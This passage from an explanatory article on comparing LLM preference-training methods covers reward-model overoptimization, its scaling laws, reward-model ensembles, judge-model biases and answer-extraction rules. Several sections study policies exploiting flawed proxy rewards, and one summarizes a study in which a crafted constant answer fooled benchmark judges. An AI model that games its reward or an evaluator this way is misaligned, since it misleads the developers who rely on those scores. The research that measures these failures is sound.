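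Li recommends testing methods at the size a developer intends to deploy. This is practical at 7 billion parameters, since his DPO run took about six hours on one GPU. If a model is too large to train several times, a developer could compare two or three candidates at several smaller sizes, retuning each one at each size. A method that leads at every size and on the intended task is a safer choice than one that ranks first in a single table.

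## Why can the training reward rise while quality falls?

Each score in the tables so far comes from one point in a model's training, usually the end. The same method might have scored higher if training had stopped earlier, even though the training reward was still rising. This effect, called overoptimization, affects comparisons because two methods rarely reach the same stage of it after the same number of steps.

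### Selecting on an imperfect score

Overoptimization begins with a selection effect that occurs even without training. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The winner usually comes top partly because it is good and partly because the reward model overrates it. On average, its score is 2.5, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error.

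*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, gives the general rule. If quality $X$ and error $Z$ both average zero, an answer with proxy score $s$ has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

In the example the fraction is one half. A better reward model, with an error variance of 0.25, would raise it to 0.8, and the winner's quality would average 1.58.

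Under this rule, choosing from more answers always improves quality, but by less than the proxy scores suggest. Quality can fall only if the proxy's errors get worse among the highest-scoring answers. Gao and colleagues expect this to happen when optimization leads to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping.

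Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tested an extreme version of this by training Llama 2 7B with PPO on a reward equal to the number of words divided by 100. The gold score, which came from a 34-billion-parameter reward model, rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell for the rest of the run, while the word-count reward kept rising. Singhal and colleagues had earlier reported better results from rewarding length. Kim and Seo suspect this was because the earlier training stopped after at most 400 steps.

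Multiplying the length reward by a penalty for repetition made the later fall much smaller. Also multiplying it by a measure of relevance to the question largely prevented the fall. Spangher and colleagues saw models collapse when the reward had no such checks.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. Finally, they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

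They measured how far the model had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, a short calculation gives this divergence. Rank all possible answers by proxy score and let $u$ be an answer's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to land anywhere, while the best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which comes to

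$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

with natural logarithms. This is 1.8 for 16 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000, so each further unit of KL takes nearly three times as many answers.

Two formulas described the gold score, measured as the gain over the starting model. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curves, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the coefficient in DPO.

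| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | $d(\alpha-\beta d)$ | $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$ |
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$, twice the peak distance | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times the peak distance |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 well. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. They preferred it to several alternatives because it fitted and extrapolated better, but it has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it can't be right near the start of training.

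Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. More preference data also helped, but only if the comparisons were new. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score, and with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were hardly better than chance. When the language model had 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

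At any given KL divergence, runs with a KL penalty had the same gold score as runs without one. The penalty only made the model stop moving away from its starting point sooner, much as ending the training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their PPO settings.

The gold score here is also only a stand-in for human judgement. One of the test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest (gold score 0.48). Out of 100, it scored an answer about a tornado highest (−0.34), and out of 30,000, one about a pothole (0.55). The gold model therefore rated the pothole answer above the correct one. These experiments measure how the small proxy model departs from the large gold model, and any error that the gold model shares with its own training labels is additional to that difference.

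### The same curve without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO is also vulnerable, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of $\beta$ each. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries of 256 posts with those in the dataset.

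For all three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), the win rate rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. Runs that were allowed to move far from the reference model often did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately. IPO was less prone to overoptimization than DPO and SLiC, and showed little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters. With 256 prompts, a single win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the exact position of each peak is uncertain. But the rise and fall appears across many runs, and DPO and SLiC showed a similar pattern with a Gemma 2 model on HH.

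The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$, the best-of-n form, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls as $d$ increases, but they don't show which of the two formulas is right.

The preference pairs again cover too few answers, which leaves DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\rho$, unconstrained for most of them. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. One labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated C. The DPO loss is lowest when the probabilities of A and B have changed by the same factor. If the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, then keeping those probabilities minimises the loss, but so does changing them to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. Unlike the earlier three-answer example from Xu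 and colleagues, this one shows the problem even though the reference model sometimes writes the unrated answer.

The same thing happened in a small network trained to choose paths through a tree. With each of the three losses, training on a single preference pair moved a substantial share of the probability to paths that were not in the data. The paths that gained probability varied a lot between repetitions.

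A developer can't detect the decline from the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy at classifying preference pairs was almost unrelated to the win rate, and for IPO the relation disappeared within each model size. The training loss didn't predict the win rate any better. A falling probability for the preferred answers doesn't by itself indicate a decline in quality, because win rates at first improved as that probability fell and only declined as it fell further.

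Answer length explains part of the overoptimization. The implicit reward followed length more closely in weaker models. But adding a length correction to the loss didn't remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse, so the models must also exploit other features.

### How much optimization can the data support?

A reward model that has seen more comparisons should stay accurate for longer, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, they argue, the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

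$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

Their derivation treats the qualities of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two limits then apply:

- A model that may move only $K$ from its starting point can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however much it knows about the answers.
- $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the labels contain no information about any others. If a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$, because even the best of many random draws is only moderately better than the average.

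The tighter limit applies. Aouad and colleagues also prove that suitably chosen comparisons achieve gains of the same order, even when the labels are noisy.

A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and the gold scores. Proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The researchers took 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, selected answers by best-of-n, and recorded the highest gold score that any $n$ achieved. They also reweighted the answers by $\exp(r/\tau)$, where $r$ is the proxy score and $\tau$ sets how strongly to favour high scores. This reweighting approximates the ideal result of KL-regularized reinforcement learning.

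A linear function of $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peak scores with clean labels, and 95% to 96% with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the clean ones. The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence that growth is slow. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ explained almost as much of the variation as the square root with clean labels (99.0% against 99.2%) and slightly more with noisy ones. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, though, statistical tests favoured the square root.

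Taken literally, the formula implies that doubling UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs would raise the achievable gain by only 3%. The real improvement could be larger because the fitted lines don't have to pass through zero.

The experiment is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the researchers increased $M$ by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. The improvement might come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons. Second, the largest $n$ corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8, while $\log M$ passes 8 at roughly 3,000 comparisons. If $p$ were close to 1, the KL limit should have applied beyond that point and flattened the curve. A small $p$ could explain why the curve didn't flatten, but the researchers didn't measure $p$.

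The theorem also doesn't explain why quality falls. Its proxy is the best possible estimate of quality given the labels, and with such a proxy a larger KL budget can't lower quality, though the gain levels off. The decline must therefore come from the ways real reward models fall short of that ideal. Aouad and colleagues also assumed normally distributed rewards, although the gold scores they examined were skewed, and they tested neither human preferences nor models trained by reinforcement learning.

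### Using several reward models

If errors in the reward model cause the decline, a developer could train several reward models and distrust any answer on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried three ways of combining the scores of five reward models that differed only in their training seed: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for variance (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*).

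Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all five give another answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5, because a single model overrates it. Using the lowest score instead of the mean gives the first answer 2 and the second 2.5. Subtracting half the variance from the mean, as the study does, gives the first answer 1 and leaves the second at 2.5. Both cautious rules therefore choose the second answer.

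The setup followed Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. In half of the experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers. For best-of-n with 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and by up to 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never declined under the two cautious rules, even with 12,500 answers, but it did decline when the proxies' scores were averaged and the labels were noisy.

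Overoptimization was harder to control with PPO. The cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a penalty 20 times as large, which also limited the gold score.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and size on human preference data, varying the random seeds for both pretraining and fine-tuning. The models had similar accuracy on held-out pairs. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time. The disagreement grew during reinforcement learning, as the language model adapted to the specific reward model used to train it.

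Ensembles beat single reward models here too, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds beat those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But ensembles could not correct errors that all members shared. For example, models trained for factuality wrote summaries that were too short, models trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

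The two studies' results probably differ because their errors came from different sources. Coste and colleagues created most of their noise by flipping labels at random, and reward models trained with different seeds can respond to random labels in different ways. But a preference for long answers throughout the human data affects every reward model in the ensemble in the same way.

More recent work has mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three output layers and got gold scores similar to those of three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other variants, including averaging the weights of several reward models into one, and notes that designs sending each answer to specialised sub-networks usually need more computation to run. Sharing most of a network saves memory but gives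 the members more errors in common, the weakness that Eisenstein and colleagues identified. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still describes overoptimization as a problem for RLHF, DPO and best-of-n.

Another remedy is to collect new labels during training and refit the reward model. If a developer does this $k$ times at equal distances, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an additional gold score of $\beta d\log k$. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but didn't test it. It assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same after each refit and that the distances add up.

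The 25 reward models also complicate comparisons between methods. A study that trains PPO against one reward model measures the combined effect of PPO and that reward model's particular errors. Training the reward model with another seed might have produced an equally accurate model but a noticeably different result.

### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose methods A and B have the same gold curve, $d(1-0.1d)$, which peaks at 2.5 when $d=5$. They differ only in speed. At every stage, A has moved half as far as B.

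| Stage of training | A: distance | A: gold score | B: distance | B: gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 | 1.6 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Middle | 3.3 | 2.2 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| Late | 4 | 2.4 | 8 | 1.6 |

B wins by 0.8 in a paper that stops training early, but A wins by 0.8 in one that trains for longer. Both measurements are correct, so repeating them or adding test prompts would not reconcile them. The methods are equal when compared at the same distance. At $d=4$, a KL divergence of 16, both score 2.4.

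When methods are compared after the same number of steps, or after one pass through the data, the result depends on how fast each method trains as well as how good it is. Giving two methods the same learning rate and $\beta$ doesn't make the comparison fair, because both settings affect how far a model moves. Tuning $\beta$ separately for each method, as Gorbatovski and colleagues did, comes closer to comparing the methods at their best. Li used fixed settings, so may have measured some methods before their peak and others after it.

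Matching the KL divergence at a single point is better, but it can still miss a real difference. If method C has the curve $d(1-0.08d)$, it leads A by only 0.08 at $d=2$, which few experiments could detect, but by 0.72 at $d=6$. Its peak is 3.1, compared with A's 2.5. Two curves can also cross, so that one method is better for small changes to the model and the other for large ones. The safest comparison evaluates several checkpoints of each method and plots gold score against KL divergence over the whole range.

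A full curve of reward against KL divergence can still mislead if all its points come from one training run. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that longer training under a stronger KL penalty could give a higher reward than a partly trained model has at the same divergence. They therefore trained a separate model to near convergence for each penalty strength. This takes several times as much computation, which may be why few method papers do it.

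### Is KL divergence a fair scale?

Gao and colleagues themselves advise against using KL divergence to compare different kinds of optimization. In their experiments, PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Best-of-n only chooses among answers that the starting model already writes, while PPO changes the model a little at every step, and some of these changes have nothing to do with the reward. A model could swap one set phrase for another in every answer, which would raise the KL divergence without making the answers better or worse. A small, well-aimed change can also alter a model's behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

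In the ensemble experiments by Coste and colleagues, the best-of-n runs ended at a KL divergence of about 8.4, while some PPO runs went beyond 150. Comparing the two methods at a KL of 8 would therefore compare best-of-n near the end of its range with PPO near its beginning.

The best-of-n formula can add to the problem because, as Eisenstein and colleagues note, it gives only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Suppose a model gives one of two answers to a prompt, each half the time. Best-of-n can at most return the better answer every time, no matter how many samples it draws, so the KL divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69. The formula gives 5.9 for 1,000 samples. The bound is much tighter for long answers, which a model seldom repeats word for word.

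Answer length also distorts the scale. The KL divergence of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so if each token contributes 0.1 on average, a 50-token answer has a KL of 5 and a 200-token answer has a KL of 20. A method that makes answers longer will appear to have moved the model further, even if it has changed the model's word-by-word choices no more than another method has.

A given KL divergence may not mean the same thing at different model sizes either. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) trained Pythia models with RLOO and found that the 6.9-billion-parameter model stayed stable while using only a small KL budget. Its main experiment replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, which is roughly what SimPO's loss implies if you ignore its length averaging and margin. At the learning rate that suited the KL penalty, all the models with the bonus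 soon overoptimized. Lower rates stabilised the smallest and largest models but not the 2.8-billion one, which never beat its SFT starting point. Each result comes from a single seed, so the pattern across sizes may be chance. Still, SimPO's good results on fixed pairs evidently don't guarantee that training without a reference model will work online.

These problems are smallest when the methods are closely related, such as DPO and IPO trained from the same SFT model on the same pairs. For methods as different as PPO and best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that plotting gold score against proxy score made the curves look much more alike, although PPO still reached a higher peak. This plot requires both methods to optimize the same reward model, which rules out DPO. Comparing each method's peak gold score avoids the choice of scale. It also matches developers' practice of keeping the best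 checkpoint, provided that one set of prompts is used to pick the checkpoint and another to report its score.

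## Can the evaluator be trusted to rank the methods?

Even a comparison that tracks each method's gold score throughout training depends on the evaluator that supplies the score. For chat models, the evaluator is usually another language model. Its random mistakes make differences between methods harder to detect. A consistent preference for one method's style is worse, because it can cause the weaker method to rank first.

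### From verdicts to a score

On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo chooses between the tested model's answer and its own, shown in random order. Its instructions, reprinted in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), are to choose the best output "from a human perspective", with quality and relevance as the only named criteria. For each prompt, the benchmark records not a simple win or loss but the probability that the judge gives to the tested model's answer, so a 60:40 preference counts as 0.6 of a win. The final score is the average over all prompts.

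Arena-Hard uses the same kind of comparison on harder, mostly technical prompts. MT-Bench instead rates each answer separately and averages the ratings. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, so the average covers 160 answers.

To calculate AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdict on each prompt $x$:

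$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\big(\theta+\phi\tanh(\Delta/s)+\psi\gamma_x\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's strength relative to GPT-4 Turbo, $\Delta$ is how much longer its answer is, $s$ is the standard deviation of that length difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt. The regression estimates $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ separately for each model. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with $\Delta$ set to zero.

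Suppose $\theta=-0.4$ and $\phi=0.6$, and ignore the difficulty term. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than GPT-4 Turbo's, its predicted chance of winning is 51%. Removing the length term lowers that to 40%.

### How much length and style matter

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked several models to answer as concisely or in as much detail as possible. Four of them scored as follows:

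| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: standard | Raw: detailed | Controlled: concise | Controlled: standard | Controlled: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 9.2 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

A single sentence in the prompt changes GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points. Length control reduces this to 10 points and almost eliminates the variation for Mixtral. For the older GPT-4, the range only falls from 13.8 points to 12.2, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it rises slightly. Some variation should remain, because a very brief answer may really be worse. But the uneven correction affects the ranking. With length control, the older GPT-4 beats Mixtral by 6.5 points under the standard prompt but loses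 by 1.4 when both are asked to be concise.

Length control also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This suggests that AlpacaEval can rank chat models that differ broadly, but it doesn't show that the benchmark can rank two versions of the same model that differ only in their preference loss. The models that fell furthest in the rankings under length control were open models trained with RLHF, which are the most similar to those in method comparisons.

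The choice between raw and length-controlled win rates can decide which method wins. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, compared SimPO with their own variant, SimUAPO-multi, on Mistral 7B. The variant led by 8.6 points on the raw win rate, 40.5% to 31.8%, but trailed by 6.5 points with length control, 22.4% to 28.9%. They repeated the evaluation three times, and the standard deviations were 0.6 points or less, so the reversal isn't due to a noisy judge.

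Even after the correction, a model's score can still change with the length, formatting and tone of its answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by changing the length it was told to aim for. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, gives scores for one Gemini model in several styles, corrected for length and formatting. The model scored 75.5 in its usual style, 62.5 without Markdown and 61.5 in a chatty style. The style instructions may have changed the content too, but the 14-point range is larger than most of the gaps between methods.

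### High scores for a constant answer

An extreme test is to submit a "null model", which returns the same text whatever the prompt. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, designed such texts to mislead the judge, without access to the benchmarks' prompts. They compared the results with the best verified scores at the time:

| Benchmark | Constant answer | Best verified model |
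|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| MT-Bench, first answer only for the constant | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Constant texts that merely claimed to be excellent answers won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. The text that did fool the judge had a raw win rate of 76.9%, and length control raised it further because the text was short.

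This result shows that a high score alone can't establish that a model answered the questions. The cheating was deliberate, though, so it isn't evidence that ordinary preference training produces anything similar. Scores are more likely to mislead when developers train against a judge or repeatedly select models by its scores, because both can favor answers that exploit the judge's weaknesses. Reading a sample of answers would expose a null model immediately.

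### Random errors and systematic errors

Suppose method A truly gives the better answer on a share $w$ of prompts, and the judge is right with probability $a$ on every pair. A gets credit when it is better and the judge is right, or when it is worse and the judge is wrong:

$$w_{\text{observed}}=wa+(1-w)(1-a)=0.5+(2a-1)(w-0.5)$$

Spangher and colleagues' judge is 70% accurate, so $2a-1$ is 0.4. A true win rate of 60% would then appear as 54%, and a true gap of 10 points between two methods would appear as 4. Detecting the smaller gap takes about six times as many prompts, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. As long as the accuracy $a$ is above one half, the better method is still ahead on average, although random errors can reverse the order in a particular sample.

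Using the formula backwards to recover the true win rate can fail, as Spangher and colleagues' results show. If the judge were right 70% of the time on every pair, even a method that always beat the SFT model would appear to win only 70% of the time. GRPO's observed win rate on summaries was 75%. With 200 prompts, that excess could be luck, but three methods also reached 69% on that task, which would imply true win rates of 97.5%. More likely, the judge is more accurate when the difference between two answers is obvious, or it shares some of the preferences that the methods learned in training.

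An evaluator's error is systematic if it depends on which method produced the answer. In the invented example below, two judges each compare answers from methods A and B on 100 prompts. A's answer is better on 55 of them and B's on 45. The second judge is biased toward B's style, so it is right more often when B's answer is better than when A's is.

| Judge | Right when A is better | Right when B is better | Total right | Verdicts for A |
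|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference for a style | 38 of 55 | 31 of 45 | 69 | 52 |
| Favours B's style | 33 of 55 | 36 of 45 | 69 | 42 |

Both judges are 69% accurate, yet the second ranks the methods in the wrong order. Adding prompts would only make the wrong result look more certain. Whether a judge is equally accurate for both methods therefore matters most, and a paper that reports only overall accuracy leaves this out.

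Randomising an experiment can turn some systematic errors into random ones. Zheng and colleagues note that GPT-4 often favours the first answer it sees. This would inflate the tested model's score if its answer always came first, but with random ordering both sides benefit about equally. Randomising the order doesn't remove a bias towards certain lengths or styles, because these are part of the answer.

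Repeating a judgement reduces only random errors. Wang and colleagues often saw the same model get different scores on the same MT-Bench question, for example 5 in one judgement and 4 in another. A one-point difference on one rating hardly affects an average over 160 ratings, but if every rating had an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two models' averages would have a standard error of 0.11. Many methods in Wang and colleagues' MT-Bench table differ by only 0.1 or 0.2.

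### What happens when the judge changes

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested five recent judge models on 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine chat systems. Each comparison had a human vote. Every judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, and its verdict counted as a tie unless it picked the same answer both times.

Nine systems form 36 pairs. The second column below counts the pairs that the judge and the humans ranked in opposite orders, calculated from the published rank correlations. Human votes clearly favoured one system in 23 pairs. The third column shows how often the judge agreed with the humans on these when it also clearly favoured one system. The last column gives the share of repeated comparisons in which the judge gave the same verdict all three times.

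| Judge | Pairs in the opposite order | Clear results that matched the human vote | Same verdict three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 | 22 of 23 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 22 of 23 | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 15 of 17 | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 17 of 19 | 85% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 | 7 of 14 | 81% |

A random ranking would reverse 18 pairs on average, so Luna's ranking was only slightly better than chance. Luna repeated its verdict on four comparisons out of five, though, so it wasn't answering at random. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, it failed to reproduce the human result reliably on 16 of the 23 pairs, Opus on 8 and Sonnet on 6. The two best judges needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs, whereas at least 50 human votes were needed on eight of them. A well-matched judge can therefore be less noisy than individual voters.

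The larger Claude models agreed with voters less than the small one did. This doesn't show that they judge correctness less well, because voters may prefer a pleasant answer to an accurate one. Rankings based on human votes can also be fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) looked for the few comparisons whose removal would change the top of a ranking. On MT-Bench, rankings from language-model judges were easier to overturn than rankings from human experts, but on Chatbot Arena neither kind was consistently harder to overturn.

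Repeating the evaluation with a judge from another company catches only the mistakes that the two judges don't share. Han and Kim found that conclusions shared by two of the three cheaper judges were right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for a single judge. The whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes, and Luna shared a conclusion with either of the other judges on only 8 of the 23 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite gained nothing from checking each other, because they made the same single mistake. Han and Kim also cite an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve judges voted on the same comparisons. When all twelve agreed, the human voter agreed with them only 60.6% of the time. Some of that disagreement must reflect individual taste, since each comparison had only one human voter.

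These were chat systems from different companies, not one model trained with different methods. Models fine-tuned from the same SFT model probably differ less in quality, which makes them harder to rank. But a judge's bias toward a particular company's models should largely cancel out in comparisons between them.

A change of judge may have reversed the ranking of SimPO and DPO on Arena-Hard. Meng and colleagues reported scores of 36.5% for SimPO and 35.2% for DPO on Llama 3 8B, but in Wang and colleagues' own runs, SimPO scored 27.7% and DPO 33.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the version of GPT used as the judge. However, they didn't score the same answers with both versions, so differences in training could also explain it. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO scored higher than DPO in both studies.

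### When the judge is related to the training data

Judges also tend to favour models related to themselves. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) had open models from several families judge one another, but never their own answers, and found extra support for models from the judge's family. Better answers didn't explain this, since the estimated effect barely changed, from 0.370 to 0.382, when the analysis took human verdicts into account. Changing which families were on the judging panel changed the winner in 18.5% of pairwise comparisons. In Han and Kim's data, Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own company's systems, but Haiku did the opposite and Luna favoured Anthropic's, so a shared company only roughly predicts a judge's bias.

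In method comparisons, the more serious overlap is between the judge and the training signal. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 Turbo is the judge on AlpacaEval 2. A method that trains on UltraFeedback can score higher by teaching the model what GPT-4 rates highly, including a particular length and style. According to Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*, this makes models chattier because GPT-4 gives higher ratings to answers that resemble its own, so the preferred half of the dataset is full of them and preference training makes them more likely.

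Gorbatovski and colleagues trained their chat models on UltraFeedback, which contains GPT-4's preference labels, and evaluated them with AlpacaEval 2, which uses a GPT-4 model as the judge. This overlap gives the trained models an advantage, but all the methods used the same labels, so part of it should cancel when the methods are compared. A method whose loss fits GPT-4's preferences more closely will still score higher, whether or not people would agree with the judge.

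*Preference Leakage* (2025) looked for a similar effect on public leaderboards. Vicuna models, which were trained on conversations with ChatGPT, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2 than in the human votes of Chatbot Arena. The GPT-4 version that judged AlpacaEval 2 ranked one place higher there. This is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because there were only three Vicuna models and the two leaderboards used different prompts.

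The overlap is closer in Spangher and colleagues' study, where the 7-billion-parameter judge and the 2-billion-parameter reward model used in training are both Gemma models. If the judge shares some of the reward model's errors, a method that exploits those errors will gain reward and also win more comparisons. In that case the judge can't serve as an independent gold evaluation, even though it is larger and wasn't used in training.

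Choosing a judge from another family reduces this risk, but you can't tell from a judge's family which styles it favours. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found that three preferred longer answers, while the fourth, Skywork, did not. It also warns that accuracy against human labels can hide such differences. A more direct check is to collect human votes on a few hundred pairs of answers from the methods being compared and see whether the judge's errors favour one method.

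### Checked answers also depend on a rule

Scores on maths problems don't depend on taste, and they can rank methods differently from the judges. In Wang and colleagues' runs on Llama 3 8B, SimPO beat DPO by 8.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 with length control but trailed it by 19.9 on the maths problems in GSM8K. Still, maths scores depend on a program finding the answer in the model's output before checking it.

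Li's untrained 3B model scored 10.69% under the strict rule for finding the answer and 62.93% under the flexible one. The choice of rule also changes what training appears to do:

| 3B model | Strict | Change from untrained | Flexible | Change from untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18.04 | +7.4 | 44.28 | −18.7 |
| DPO | 16.45 | +5.8 | 42.91 | −20.0 |
| SimPO | 6.90 | −3.8 | 40.56 | −22.4 |

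SFT and DPO improve the model under the strict rule, but all three methods make it much worse under the flexible rule. The methods rank in the same order under both rules, but the gap between first and last shrinks from 11.1 points under the strict rule to 3.7 under the flexible one.

This further weakens Li's claim that SimPO goes from worst to best as models grow. He reports both rules for his original runs at three sizes, which give SimPO the following leads:

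| SimPO's lead | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over SFT, strict | −11.2 | −11.1 | +9.4 |
| Over SFT, flexible | −12.5 | −3.7 | +0.7 |
| Over DPO, strict | −7.7 | −9.6 | +2.0 |
| Over DPO, flexible | −6.8 | −2.4 | −4.0 |

Between 3B and 7B, SimPO gains 20.5 points relative to SFT under the strict rule but only 4.4 under the flexible one. Most of the apparent reversal between those sizes therefore comes from how the models format their answers, which Li also names as the main cause. But SimPO catches up with SFT from 1.5B to 7B under either rule.

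The flexible rule isn't reliable either. SimPO's score at 7B falls from 85.82% under the strict rule to 80.97% under the flexible one, so the flexible rule rejected at least 64 answers that the strict rule had marked correct. It may have picked up a different number elsewhere in the output. If those answers were correct, SimPO's first place at 7B could be genuine. Reading the outputs on which the two rules disagree would settle this, and it wouldn't take long because there are only 1,319 test problems.

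Which scoring rule is more useful depends on the application. If another program will read the model's output, the model has to follow the format, so the strict score is relevant. If a student will read it, a correct answer in the wrong format is still correct. A study that claims to compare mathematical ability should report both scores and explain any large gap between them.

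## How much does the result change when the same training is repeated?

Repeating the same training with a different seed usually changes the resulting model's score, even with a perfect evaluator. Many papers include only one training run per method, so readers can't tell whether a two-point lead comes from the method or from chance variation between runs.

### Where the variation comes from

The training seed doesn't control all the variation between runs, and some sources affect only certain methods.

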